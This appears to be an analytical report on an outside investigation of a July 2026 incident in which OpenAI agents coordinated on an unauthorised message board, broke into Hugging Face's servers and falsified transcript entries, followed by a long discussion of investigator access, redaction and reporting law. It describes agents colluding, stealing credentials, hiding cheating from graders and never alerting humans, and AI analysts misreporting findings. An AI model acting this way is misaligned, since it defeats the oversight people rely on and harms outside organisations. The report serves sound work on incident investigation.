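No agent told a human, and the search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. Some reasoned that reporting was not their job. Others reasoned that they had nobody to report to, although they did not look for a way to report. Developers could easily test the second explanation by giving agents a reporting channel and seeing whether any use it.

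### Comparison with OpenAI's report

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day. The investigators had not seen it beforehand and had not agreed to verify it, but OpenAI says their work informed its analysis. Both reports also relied on OpenAI's records, so where they agree, neither is fully independent confirmation of the other.

They differ most clearly on motive. OpenAI presents the attack mainly as an attempt to find or steal solutions, close to what it had said on 21 July. It mentions elsewhere that models tried to hide their cheating from the automated graders, but does not offer this as a reason for breaking into Hugging Face. Its account of the break-in also leaves out that agents could already compute the flags, and without that fact, stealing the answers is the natural explanation.

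OpenAI describes the message board but does not say how many agents used it or joined the attack. The public learned those numbers from three outsiders, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt. It also learned from them the breakdown of the agents' motives, how agents organised and sacrificed their runs, that none of them alerted a human, and what share of transcripts had falsified entries. OpenAI's staff had the same records and may have known some of this already.

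OpenAI's report is much stronger on what the agents did to Hugging Face's systems. It says, for example, that they ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets. The outsiders relied on the two companies' timelines for some technical details.

One OpenAI researcher told the outsiders that agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain settings, which might explain why they started using the message board so readily. OpenAI's review of a training run that contributed to the internal model supports this. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level during the run, but serious cases, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply. OpenAI also found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the board. These findings come closer to identifying a cause than anything in the outside report, but nobody outside the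 company has checked them.

The two reports are hard to reconcile on tampering. OpenAI states that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately receive. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found false entries in transcripts that OpenAI had given them as unredacted records. Both statements can be true if OpenAI's monitors use a different log, but OpenAI does not say in its report that they do. This matters because the company's plans rely heavily on software that reads agents' reasoning and actions to catch misbehaviour. Somewhat reassuringly, the investigators found no agents disguising their reasoning to fool the scorer. The agents wrote openly about the cheating even as they tried to falsify the record of their actions.

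### How reliable the findings are

The investigators found falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts (about 7%), all of them easy to spot. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". The true number is probably higher, because the search missed several known cases, including one by PHASEONE10841.

A skilful forgery would be harder to find than a clumsy one. Wijk and colleagues found no intermediate attempts at forgery, and they argue that agents capable of removing every trace would probably have left some. That is a good reason to trust most of the record, though it cannot rule out a few successful forgeries.

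The transcripts cover a little over 90% of what agents did on the board between 7 and 13 July. The rest is missing because an agent's computing environment reset or its transcript ended early. Agents also exchanged some messages elsewhere. These gaps hardly affect a count of 1,200 agents or a description of their main projects, but they matter more for rare events, since a single attempt to warn or deceive a human could easily fall within them.

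The dependence on AI analysts is a more serious weakness. One of them left a large amount of data out of an early graph, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators took some time to notice these errors and expect that others remain.

The analysts also tended to side with the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless description. The analyst's summary did not make the deception clear. A second analyst, reviewing the case, suggested that the first might have made it sound too worrying, partly because other agents on the board had approved the submission. The investigators' finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans comes from the same kind of analysis, so it deserves less confidence than their description of what agents posted on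 the board.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they admit they might have missed it if it had. Reading so much about agents helping one another could even have encouraged it to protect them. The investigators might have reduced this risk by having another developer's model repeat the most sensitive searches. They could not have sent the transcripts to a rival company, but Hugging Face had already analysed the attack with a freely available model running on its own machines. Such a model might have been less capable, but it would have had no connection to the agents under investigation.

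The report's two best-known numbers rest on different kinds of evidence. The figure of about 1,200 agents closely matches the 1,196 transcripts found by a plain text search, which anyone with the files could repeat. The figure of about 700 attackers comes from GPT-5.6 Sol's judgement of what each agent was doing. It includes agents that took steps towards the attack, such as looking for exposed Hugging Face passwords, and some may have taken part only briefly. If the 700 figure becomes important in California's case against OpenAI, somebody will have to decide what counts as joining an attack and review the transcripts again.

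The investigators say that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of their analysts' mistakes. The investigators did not have that time, and they were still adding material after they had left OpenAI's offices. One late addition concerns an agent that others were pressing to sacrifice its run. Its reasoning suggests that it gave in, but the investigators could not confirm this because by then they could no longer open the transcript.

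## Giving investigators access to models, records and staff

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt could read OpenAI's transcripts only in its offices. They could not run the internal model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. So they could study what the agents had done but not test whether the same model would have behaved better with a different task or clearer instructions.

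### Levels of access

Researchers who study AI audits usually classify access by how much of a system an outsider can see and use. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines the common terms. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to the system and study its outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's internals, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the values it computes as it runs, and train the model further. Grey-box access gives a limited view of those internals. Outside-the-box access gives the auditor information about how the developer built and deployed the system.

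*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the same colour terms for incidents, but defines grey-box access as access to logs, prompts and records of an agent's actions, without the model's weights. A business that uses another company's model typically has this kind of access. A contract that promises "grey-box access" could therefore give an investigator either server logs or a partial view of the model's calculations. Even white-box access typically leaves out the training data, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). A contract is safer if it lists each item the investigator can access.

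The OpenAI investigation doesn't match any level on these scales exactly. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that auditors should have at least black-box access. The investigators had less than that for the internal model, but they had more than a thousand of its chains of thought, which black-box access would not have given them.

| Access | What it can help establish | What it leaves open |
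|---|---|---|
| Public product | Whether the product misbehaves today with its safeguards on | What happened in private conversations or internal tests; how an older version behaved |
| Model without safeguards | What the model can do and how often it tries | Whether the product's safeguards would have stopped it |
| Transcripts | What instructions the agent received and what it appeared to do | Whether the record is complete and genuine; what the agent would do in other conditions |
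| Chains of thought | What reasons the model wrote down | Whether those reasons drove its actions |
| System logs | Which commands ran, when, and what they reached | Why the model chose them |
| Staff interviews | How staff collected the data and interpreted the behaviour | Anything staff do not know, misremember or keep back |
| Earlier checkpoints | When in training the behaviour appeared | What caused it |
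| Training data | Whether training contained or rewarded similar behaviour | Whether different training would have prevented it |

Testing the public product is easy and shows how that version behaves, so it is a good place to start when a chatbot is failing its customers. Such testing would have revealed little about the July attack, because OpenAI had never released the internal model and had switched off the classifiers for the tests.

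An investigator who reruns a model after an incident could cause another one. Running the model without safeguards can reveal more, but it also increases the danger. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access while it was running without its cyber safeguards. The model took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet.

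Transcripts can reveal incidents that nobody had noticed. Anthropic found three break-ins by its models while reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity tests, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). But a transcript contains only what the recording software captured, and in July some agents had learned to make the transcript show one command while another ran.

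System logs stored out of the agents' reach might have revealed those substitutions. The logs might also have shown why so many agents stopped at once early on 12 July, which Wijk and colleagues could not determine. The researchers had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, and they saw only one transcript from before OpenAI rebuilt the package server on 6 July. For the days between the run it recorded and the rebuild, they relied on OpenAI's assurance that they were not missing any critical steps.

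Interviews can point to things outside the records. Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May, which transcripts from July could not have shown. They also said that OpenAI's search for severe deception had found nothing notable so far. The investigators could report this but could not check it by interviewing more people.

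Checkpoints and training data matter most for working out the cause. OpenAI's staff found that cheating had increased during training. An outsider with a series of checkpoints could give each one the same impossible task and see when the cheating began. They could then look in the training data for what might have changed at that point. To confirm the cause, somebody would have to retrain a model without the suspect material, which could be very expensive.

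Wijk and colleagues list three questions from METR's earlier proposal that the agreed scope of their investigation excluded: whether the attack belonged to a broader pattern of incidents, whether the agents would have done something worse in different circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. The investigators would also have needed more access than they had to answer the last two. The second is hard to answer without running the model, and the third requires training records and probably checkpoints.

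Outside reviewers sometimes have only the company's own report, so they can criticise its reasoning but have little basis for disputing its facts. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called "relatively lightweight". For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also supplied extensive non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Neither review was an incident investigation, but investigators given only a company's report would face the same limit.

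### The withdrawn model

OpenAI had good reason to restrict access to the internal model after agents running on it broke into another company. Confidentiality was probably not the main obstacle to giving outside investigators access. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had each let METR use their most capable internal models, with access to their raw chains of thought, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

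Encrypting a model keeps it intact but stops people from using it. OpenAI could presumably still allow experiments on a sealed copy that investigators can test but cannot take away. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* describes a similar arrangement called "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can indirectly run any process they like on a model but cannot copy its weights. After an incident, investigators could design the experiments and the developer's staff could run them in a controlled room with no network connection.

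In a useful experiment, staff would take a real transcript and give the model everything the agent had seen up to the moment it learned about the stolen Hugging Face credentials, then let the model continue from there 100 times. They would repeat this after changing one detail, such as telling the model that nobody would check its transcript for cheating. If the number of attempted attacks fell from 90 to 10, the imagined check would look like a major cause. The investigators reached much the same conclusion by reading transcripts, but an experiment would be stronger evidence.

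The experiment could not recreate the whole incident, in which agents influenced one another for days. The experiment would also need imitation Hugging Face servers, and a model that recognised them as fake might behave differently. The investigators could run GPT-5.6 Sol, but few of the attacking agents ran on it, so its results might not apply to the internal model.

The sealed copy could escape. In July, agents reached the internet through a server meant only to supply software packages, so staff would have to load all the necessary software beforehand and leave no outside connection, not even a restricted one. They would also have to inspect the results before anybody took them out, because a transcript could contain a working attack or a stolen password. Somebody might try to steal the model, so the developer should keep the only copy. These precautions would slow the work, so the developer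 should save it for questions that investigators cannot answer from the records, and start only after responders have contained the incident.

Even standing access for outside evaluators would not guarantee that they could use a model the company has withdrawn. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that on 15 October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators with such access could look up many records themselves instead of waiting for staff to send them. But OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that its own researchers could not use the internal model,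 so ordinary employee access would not have been enough. A company has to decide separately who may use a withdrawn model.

### Obstacles to reading the records

The investigators needed an AI model to read the transcripts, but GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber classifiers, which are safety filters, interfered with the analysis. Commercial models' safeguards had blocked Hugging Face's analysis in the same way. OpenAI provided a version without the classifiers, which Wijk and colleagues call crucial to their work. A less cooperative developer could have halted the investigation by withholding such a version, even if it had handed over every document.

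Processing speed also constrained the investigators. OpenAI let them process 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit, 180 million on the second and 400 million on the third. Assuming the 1,300 transcripts averaged five million tokens each, reading them all once would take about 2 hours 40 minutes at the original limit. The twelve passes that the investigators made would take more than 32 hours, most of a two-day visit even if they worked through the night. At 400 million tokens a minute, they would take just over three hours.

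Faster processing gave people more to read. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators had no time to read and use much of the output from three of the twelve passes, including one on sophisticated attempts to evade security checks. Another week with the results might have helped them more than a higher limit.

The investigators also had to estimate the missing timestamps, because OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them within the time and computing power available. In their main test, the worst estimate was off by about nine hours. The estimates placed one agent's apparent tampering with its transcript before the message board existed, which the investigators now think was a mistake. They also found three agents that seemed to have forged command output before the agent whose method spread through the message board. If the estimated times are right,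 several agents discovered the technique independently, but if they are wrong, those three may have copied it.

Outside investigators also depend on the company to choose which records they see. OpenAI's first selection had missed most of the attack. On 13 August, before their last visit, the investigators sent OpenAI a list of the information they would need to check whether a larger set of records was complete. OpenAI agreed to provide most of it. It would help investigators to send such a list on the first day and to ask what rule the company used to select the records.

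OpenAI could have refused to give investigators access. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams say that, as far as they know, everybody who examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and examine the systems involved. Such a body could have demanded the fuller set of transcripts at the start, but it would still have had to wait for OpenAI's staff to collect them.

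### Checking for missing records

On their third visit, the investigators used the message board to check whether the transcripts were complete. They took a random sample of 100 messages posted between 7 and 13 July, excluding files, and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the point where each one was written. If the transcripts were complete, the search should have found all 100.

Even if it had found all 100, some transcripts could still have been missing. If a share *p* of all messages came from missing transcripts, the chance that none of the 100 drawn messages did would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. When *p* is 3%, that chance is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%. A perfect result would therefore have allowed the investigators to say with 95% confidence that less than about 3% of messages came from missing transcripts.

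The actual result was a little worse. The search found the exact action that produced 93 of the messages. For six more, it found the agent that had probably written the message, or a script that had sent it, but not the exact action. It could not trace the remaining message at all. (The detailed breakdown in the report adds up to 101, so one of the categories is probably too high by one.)

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of activity on the board. One message in the sample of 100 was untraced, so the best estimate is that agents outside the dataset wrote 1% of the messages, with a 95% upper limit of just under 5%. The sample therefore supports the claim of "over 95%", but "well over" is supported only by the best estimate.

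The transcripts of those agents also had gaps. The search failed to find the exact action for seven messages, which suggests that about 7% of the activity was missing, with an upper limit of about 13%. When an agent's computing environment reset, the agent lost the recent part of its transcript and its memory of that part. Two of the sampled messages came from an agent that later found its own posts and did not remember sending them. Using a separate method, the investigators estimated that resets had removed 3–4% of the agents' activity after they found the board.

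The number of messages that investigators can trace to transcripts also depends on how carefully they search. In a similar check on the second visit, 15 of the 100 sampled messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of them to the transcripts they had at the time. OpenAI searched more carefully for the same 15 and traced six. It then drew a larger sample, which included about 300 messages concerning the attack, and traced 25% of them. When a search fails, the transcript may be missing or the searcher may have overlooked it.

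A sample of even a million messages from the board would leave out any that agents sent elsewhere. The investigators knew that agents had also left messages in another part of the package server's cache and in the names of made-up discussion pages, and had shared files through an outside service and Hugging Face datasets. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the package server. The investigators found this estimate consistent with what they had seen but did not examine it carefully. They think the channels outside the server carried only a small minority of the relevant messages.

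The transcripts had the same gap, because OpenAI had selected the final set by searching for the main board's address and message marker. An agent that used only an unknown channel would be missing from both sets of records, and the check could still trace all 100 messages despite that omission. The investigators found one channel partly by luck. A search for alternative channels had missed messages hidden in descriptive labels on the server's files, but a search for agents trying to delete messages found them.

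To look for unknown channels, investigators need records that do not depend on the known one. They could take a random sample of 100 actions that Hugging Face reconstructed from its own records and try to match them to OpenAI's transcripts. Any action without a match might have come from an agent that never used the board. Network logs could also reveal contacts with other services, if somebody kept the logs and the agents did not alter them.

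### The risk of letting outsiders in

Outside evaluators hold information that criminals would like to steal, and two attacks on METR in 2026 show how evaluators' defences can fail. METR (2026) sorts companies' data into four classes by sensitivity. Information about companies' internal incidents is in the most sensitive class, and hidden chains of thought and access to models without safeguards are in the second. The OpenAI investigation involved all three.

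In March, a METR researcher ran AI agents on a personal cloud server through an app written largely by AI. A flaw in the app silently turned off its login check, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker asked one of the agents for the key it used to access a developer's public models, and the agent supplied it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits that the developer had given METR for free.

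METR was slow to notice the theft partly because its evaluations normally use enormous numbers of tokens and produce many spurious errors. Its credits were free, so no bill arrived to alert anyone, and the key had no spending limit. Theft could go unnoticed in the same way during an incident investigation with free credits and unusually high processing limits.

In May, somebody warned METR that hackers were targeting it, possibly to gain access to frontier models. The attackers used AI agents to look for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into giving up their passwords. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a way to search its unpublished data. The database was supposed to contain only results from non-sensitive models, but it also held some sensitive model output. METR took nearly all its public services offline, then restored the vulnerable one a few days later without noticing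 the flaw. An independent security researcher later found the flaw and reported it.

METR believes nobody stole confidential company data in either incident. Its security consultant, Calif, checked METR's findings about the March theft and made its own assessment. The attackers in May briefly probed the exposed service, but METR found no sign that they discovered the flaw. METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public services from its internal systems and increased its monitoring. Most of this comes from METR's own account, which it showed in draft to several of the AI companies it works with. Still, the account is detailed, and METR discloses some embarrassing mistakes in it.

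These incidents are a good reason to limit what evaluators take away, but a weak reason to deny them access. Leaving everything with the developer was also risky, because OpenAI's own staff had failed to stop agents from reading the company's stored secrets. OpenAI limited copying by having the investigators work in its offices, although it sent a draft and some supporting material to their own accounts after the first visit.

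Because the investigators worked on site, they could not check details as they wrote. A developer could help by letting evaluators view records remotely, without downloading them, on company laptops such as those Anthropic gave METR. It could log what they open and later withdraw access, but it should wait until the report is finished so that they can go back to a transcript when a sentence in the draft depends on it.

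## Agreeing scope, confidentiality and publication

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt arrived at OpenAI's offices on 29 July 2026 and agreed with the company that day on the seven questions they would investigate. OpenAI also accepted at the outset that they could publish an outline of the terms, but it could remove any other non-public information from their report.

A company has little time to negotiate a contract during an incident. External evaluators and red teams have little bargaining power, because the company can invite someone else or no one. Most of the contract's clauses protect a legitimate interest, but almost any of them can also distort what the public eventually reads.

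### Questions and dates

A limited set of questions saves staff time, keeps outsiders away from unrelated secrets and gives them a job they can finish. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI chose its dates, 26 June and 13 July, because a model first gained administrator control of the package server on the first and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened on the second.

The investigators could not check whether 26 June was the first time. The end date also excluded the next six days, when agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems. Those days mattered even to a study of the Hugging Face attack, because agents might have used their new control to alter the earlier records. The investigators had no transcripts from the later break-in to check whether this had happened.

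When a question is out of scope, readers can also take a related answer to cover more than it does. The investigators reported OpenAI's statement that it did not intend to release the internal research model. They were not allowed to examine whether that model would have influenced OpenAI's products indirectly, for example by generating training data for other models. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that the research model had no connection to the products.

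It is safer to treat the dates as a starting point and let investigators follow evidence outside them. Anthropic has agreed to something like this for METR's investigation of incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Collecting transcripts for METR in August had already led Anthropic's staff to a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that their first search had missed.

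### Duration and payment

A deadline stops an investigation from tying up staff for months. OpenAI gave its investigators four more days than planned, but they had no right to the extra time.

METR's incident agreement with Anthropic runs for an initial eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary, but a company that must consent to an extension can refuse one just as the findings become uncomfortable. A fairer clause would automatically extend the investigation by a day for each day the company is late with records.

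An investigator who depends on a client's fee has a reason to keep the client happy. METR takes no fee, but it could not have read OpenAI's transcripts in six days without free computing credits from the company. ETV Bharat notes that the companies METR works with also supply access and tokens for its evaluations and research.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that independent evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Evaluators of unreleased models will struggle to be operationally independent, since only the developer can supply the models. A contract can at least fix how much computing the evaluators get, so that the company cannot reduce it after reading an unwelcome draft.

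### Secrecy and the redaction right

A secrecy clause limits what investigators may tell anyone, and a redaction right lets the company remove material from their report. Both have good uses. The transcripts from July contained working attacks and stolen passwords, and evaluators can lose data too. METR (2026) describes its own two security incidents as near-misses.

A right to remove "any non-public information" is too broad, because almost everything investigators learn inside a company is non-public. It would have let OpenAI delete the fact that 1,200 agents had used a message board. OpenAI removed only some context on how it had trained and used the internal model, some figures for the length of the transcripts, and part of the name of the newer PHASEONE agent, all to protect its intellectual property.

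OpenAI also limited how much the investigators could quote. Their private report to the company contained over 100 raw excerpts from the agents' chains of thought, and the company let them publish thirty. They paraphrased others in curly brackets and marked passages they were not sure they had understood. They handled the limit carefully, but it still weakened the evidence on motive, because the case that agents were mainly after the scorer rests heavily on what the agents wrote, and readers can check no more than thirty passages in the original words.

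Only OpenAI's staff have published an account of how the behaviour developed in training, and without more context on that training, readers have little to test the account against.

A contract can instead list the kinds of material the company may remove. In October 2026 Anthropic adopted narrower terms for the METR staff who now have employee-level access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can require only narrowly defined redactions, and that METR may question them in public if it does not reveal what they cover.

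Press accounts of these terms differ on one point. CNA reports that Anthropic may redact customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture, while NDTV reports that customer data, privileged material and model architecture are off limits altogether. Evaluators can tell the public whether a redaction matters only if they have read the redacted passage.

### The veto and the right to describe the terms

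A company with a veto can block a whole report. Anthropic had a veto over Jurkovic and colleagues' October 2026 review of part of its risk report, but it did not block the review or redact any of it. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic commented, but changed none of their conclusions.

When a company can veto the publication of a review, the public usually learns of the veto only if the company does not use it. If Anthropic had blocked the review, there would have been no published page to disclose this. A series of favourable reviews published under a veto is therefore weak evidence, even if every reviewer was honest. A veto may be acceptable when a company hires a firm for private advice, but an investigation meant to inform the public should not have one.

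Anthropic still uses the stricter terms for some evaluators. It is developing three levels of access, and evaluators at the first level need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at that level while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom afterwards.

A company gives up very little by letting evaluators describe the terms of their work. OpenAI allowed this, so anyone can see what Wijk and colleagues were not allowed to investigate. METR also publishes a redaction statement, a short note on whether the removed material mattered to its conclusions. In its statement on the August report, METR wrote that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond the cuts noted in the text. METR had published nearly the same statement about the four companies in its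 earlier Frontier Risk Report.

These statements cover only redactions, and they rest on the evaluators' own judgement of what was "important", which is limited to what they have seen. OpenAI also commented on drafts of the August report, and in response the investigators made corrections and changed some of its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Most of those edits may have been improvements, but a shift of emphasis can change what readers remember even if every fact stays the same. A company should therefore put its comments in writing and let the investigators publish any that changed the report's meaning.

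### Liability and the freedom to warn

A liability clause settles who pays if an evaluator leaks a working attack, or if an AI agent the evaluator is running breaks into somebody's computer. The second is plausible. When METR described its security problems in August, it said it had also begun checking its own evaluations for agents hacking third parties, and that an initial scan had found no evidence of this.

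A company can reasonably want compensation if an outsider's carelessness harms its customers. But a nonprofit that faces unlimited damages for breaching confidentiality will leave every borderline fact out of its report, including facts the company would have allowed. The contract can cap damages for honest mistakes and state that accurate criticism is not a breach.

The secrecy clause should also include an exception that lets investigators warn victims. Investigators reading thousands of transcripts may be the first to notice that an agent has harmed an organisation that nobody has told. Wijk and colleagues left some of OpenAI's search terms out of their report because they named outside services that nobody had publicly linked to the incident. This was probably considerate, since appearing in a list of search terms does not prove that a service was harmed. But if investigators do find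 harm and the company is slow to act, strict secrecy would prevent them from warning the victim, who would remain exposed.

In the Medicare case, 29 days passed between OpenAI documenting the break-in and reporting it. A better clause would require investigators to tell the company first and give it, say, 24 hours to warn the victim. After that, the investigators could warn the victim themselves, stating only when the intrusion happened, which system it reached and which passwords to change. The victim does not need the transcripts to start responding.

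### METR's engagements compared

METR has worked under quite different terms within a few months, even with the same company. Only the first two engagements below concern incidents. The October and November reviews are ordinary assessments of Anthropic's risk reporting and of how fast its research is moving. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the November work is separate from METR's investigation of hacking by AI agents.

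METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the longer of the two November documents. METR published it alongside its review of the automated research section of Anthropic's August risk report.

| Engagement | Questions and period | Time and payment | Control over publication | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI incident, published August 2026 (Wijk and colleagues) | Seven agreed questions; dates set by OpenAI; safeguards, company response and training excluded | Two days, later six; no fee; about $400,000 in credits | OpenAI could redact anything non-public except an outline of the terms | Thirty raw reasoning excerpts allowed; no important redactions left unexplained |
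| Anthropic incidents, announced September 2026 (Anthropic) | Four incidents; transcripts from outside the period included; staff may share confidential information | Eight weeks at first, extendable by mutual agreement; METR takes no fees | October terms let METR publish on incidents without approval, with limited redactions | A fourth incident found while staff collected the records |
| Ordinary review of misalignment section, October 2026 (Jurkovic and colleagues) | One section of Anthropic's risk report, judged from the internal version alone | A "relatively lightweight" review; METR takes no fees | Anthropic could veto or redact | No redactions and no changed conclusions |
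| Ordinary assessments of research speed and its risks, November 2026 (METR) | How far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research; one section of its risk report | About 11 weeks; METR takes no fees | Anthropic could redact anything non-public; METR could disclose that it had | Most of the best evidence removed from the research-speed assessment |

Anthropic signed the incident agreement at least five weeks before it announced the October terms. Whether those terms also apply to the earlier agreement will matter a good deal when METR publishes its findings.

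The redaction right is identical in the first and last rows, but the resulting reports were very different. OpenAI used it sparingly, while Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Investigators who accept such a clause cannot know in advance how much the company will redact.

### Whether OpenAI's terms prevented real independence

According to CNA, researchers and evaluators worry that leading laboratories can influence outside reviews by restricting publication and controlling access. Experts quoted by NDTV say the companies also choose their own reviewers. NDTV also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though Anthropic later became more open in the talks.

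The August investigation is open to criticism on several grounds. OpenAI chose the investigators, set the dates, supplied every internal record and could cut material from the report. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident, including the restart of 7 July. The restart was arguably the most damaging subject for the company, and the only outsiders it had let in to study the agents' behaviour had agreed not to examine it.

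The investigators also acknowledge a pressure that did not come from the terms of their agreement. They write in a footnote that METR relies on good relationships with companies, and that they knew a report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. They say these concerns "impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

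Their best defence is that OpenAI collected the fuller set of transcripts that exposed the falsified records, when it could have let the 7 August draft go out with its caveat about missing events and saved itself further embarrassment. The published report also contradicts OpenAI's explanation of the attack, which an evaluator under OpenAI's control would have been unlikely to do.

The redaction statement supports the investigators too, because in it METR tells readers that no important cut went unmentioned. METR would be dishonest to sign it if OpenAI had removed an inconvenient finding without disclosure, and nothing suggests that OpenAI did.

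METR has criticised companies elsewhere. In its March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the overall risk was very low but called several supporting claims weak. In November it said Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", although Anthropic had as broad a right to redact as OpenAI.

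The charge is too strong as it stands. The investigators were independent enough to reach their own view of what the agents did and to publish it, even though OpenAI did not share it. But they could not choose what to investigate, so their report does not clear OpenAI's management.

The footnote is harder to dismiss. While investigations remain voluntary, it is reasonable to worry about scaring companies away, since one harsh report could deprive the public of every later one. But that worry gives every investigator a reason to soften the wording, and readers cannot tell which judgement calls it affected. The admission is honest and helps readers treat the report with some caution. It would help more if someone other than the developer had a say in the scope. Hugging Face, for example, could have been asked which questions it wanted answered.

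### Anthropic's defence of heavy redaction

In November METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions about risk freely but removed most of the evidence behind them. The company said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

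Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision partly on safety grounds, arguing that helping other developers move faster would worsen the risks METR was studying. He thought the company had decided correctly but said it was still weighing the downsides, and he promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis. He pointed out that this work had begun well before the arrangement for embedded evaluators, so the cuts are not a test of the October terms.

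METR replied that the public now has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. For example, METR reported no convincing evidence that a shortage of computing power, data or new methods would hold Anthropic back significantly within a year, but thezvi laments in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of those bottlenecks. Outside experts would especially want to see that analysis because METR says its view changed during the assessment and it may have missed some bottlenecks.

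METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. That makes it harder to trust someone else's reading of it, because another reader might reach a different conclusion but can't examine the redacted evidence.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three who investigated OpenAI, made the general case against this kind of secrecy in September, writing in a personal capacity and before the November redactions. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the science of losing control of AI is still too young for evaluators to act like auditors. Companies do not make standardised claims that an evaluator can confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control. She doubts that a field can develop safety standards while it has to rely on opaque judgement.

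McCandlish's argument is serious when applied to a report on how to do AI research faster, but it applies poorly to incidents. Learning that agents feared a scorer would read their transcripts does not help a rival train a better model. Details of an unpatched flaw could help an attacker, but the company can ask for a delay until the vendor fixes it. The excerpts and training history that OpenAI held back fall somewhere in between.

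In November, METR reduced the loss by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A company could go further and show the full report to a second evaluator or a government institute, which would then publish whether it agreed. That would keep the confidential material from rivals without making the public rely on a single reader.

### Reporting duties that a contract cannot remove

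A developer may have to report an incident to the authorities, whatever the terms of the contract. Laws in the EU, California and New York set different deadlines.

| Rule | What it covers | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | August 2025 |
| EU code of practice for those models (voluntary) | The same duty, in more detail | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Signatories include OpenAI and Anthropic |
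| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems, such as software for hiring | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | High-risk duties begin in December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents involving frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | January 2026 |
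| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents involving frontier models | 72 hours | January 2027 |

These deadlines are outer limits, and a developer should not wait for an outside report before meeting them. Wijk and colleagues published their report 37 days after OpenAI had linked its agents to the attack. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, and California lets a developer amend its report when it learns more.

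Article 73 also bars a provider from altering the system during its investigation in a way that could affect a later assessment of the cause, unless it has first told the authorities. A company that retrains a failing product to see whether the problem goes away could break this rule, and would also destroy evidence its own evaluators need.

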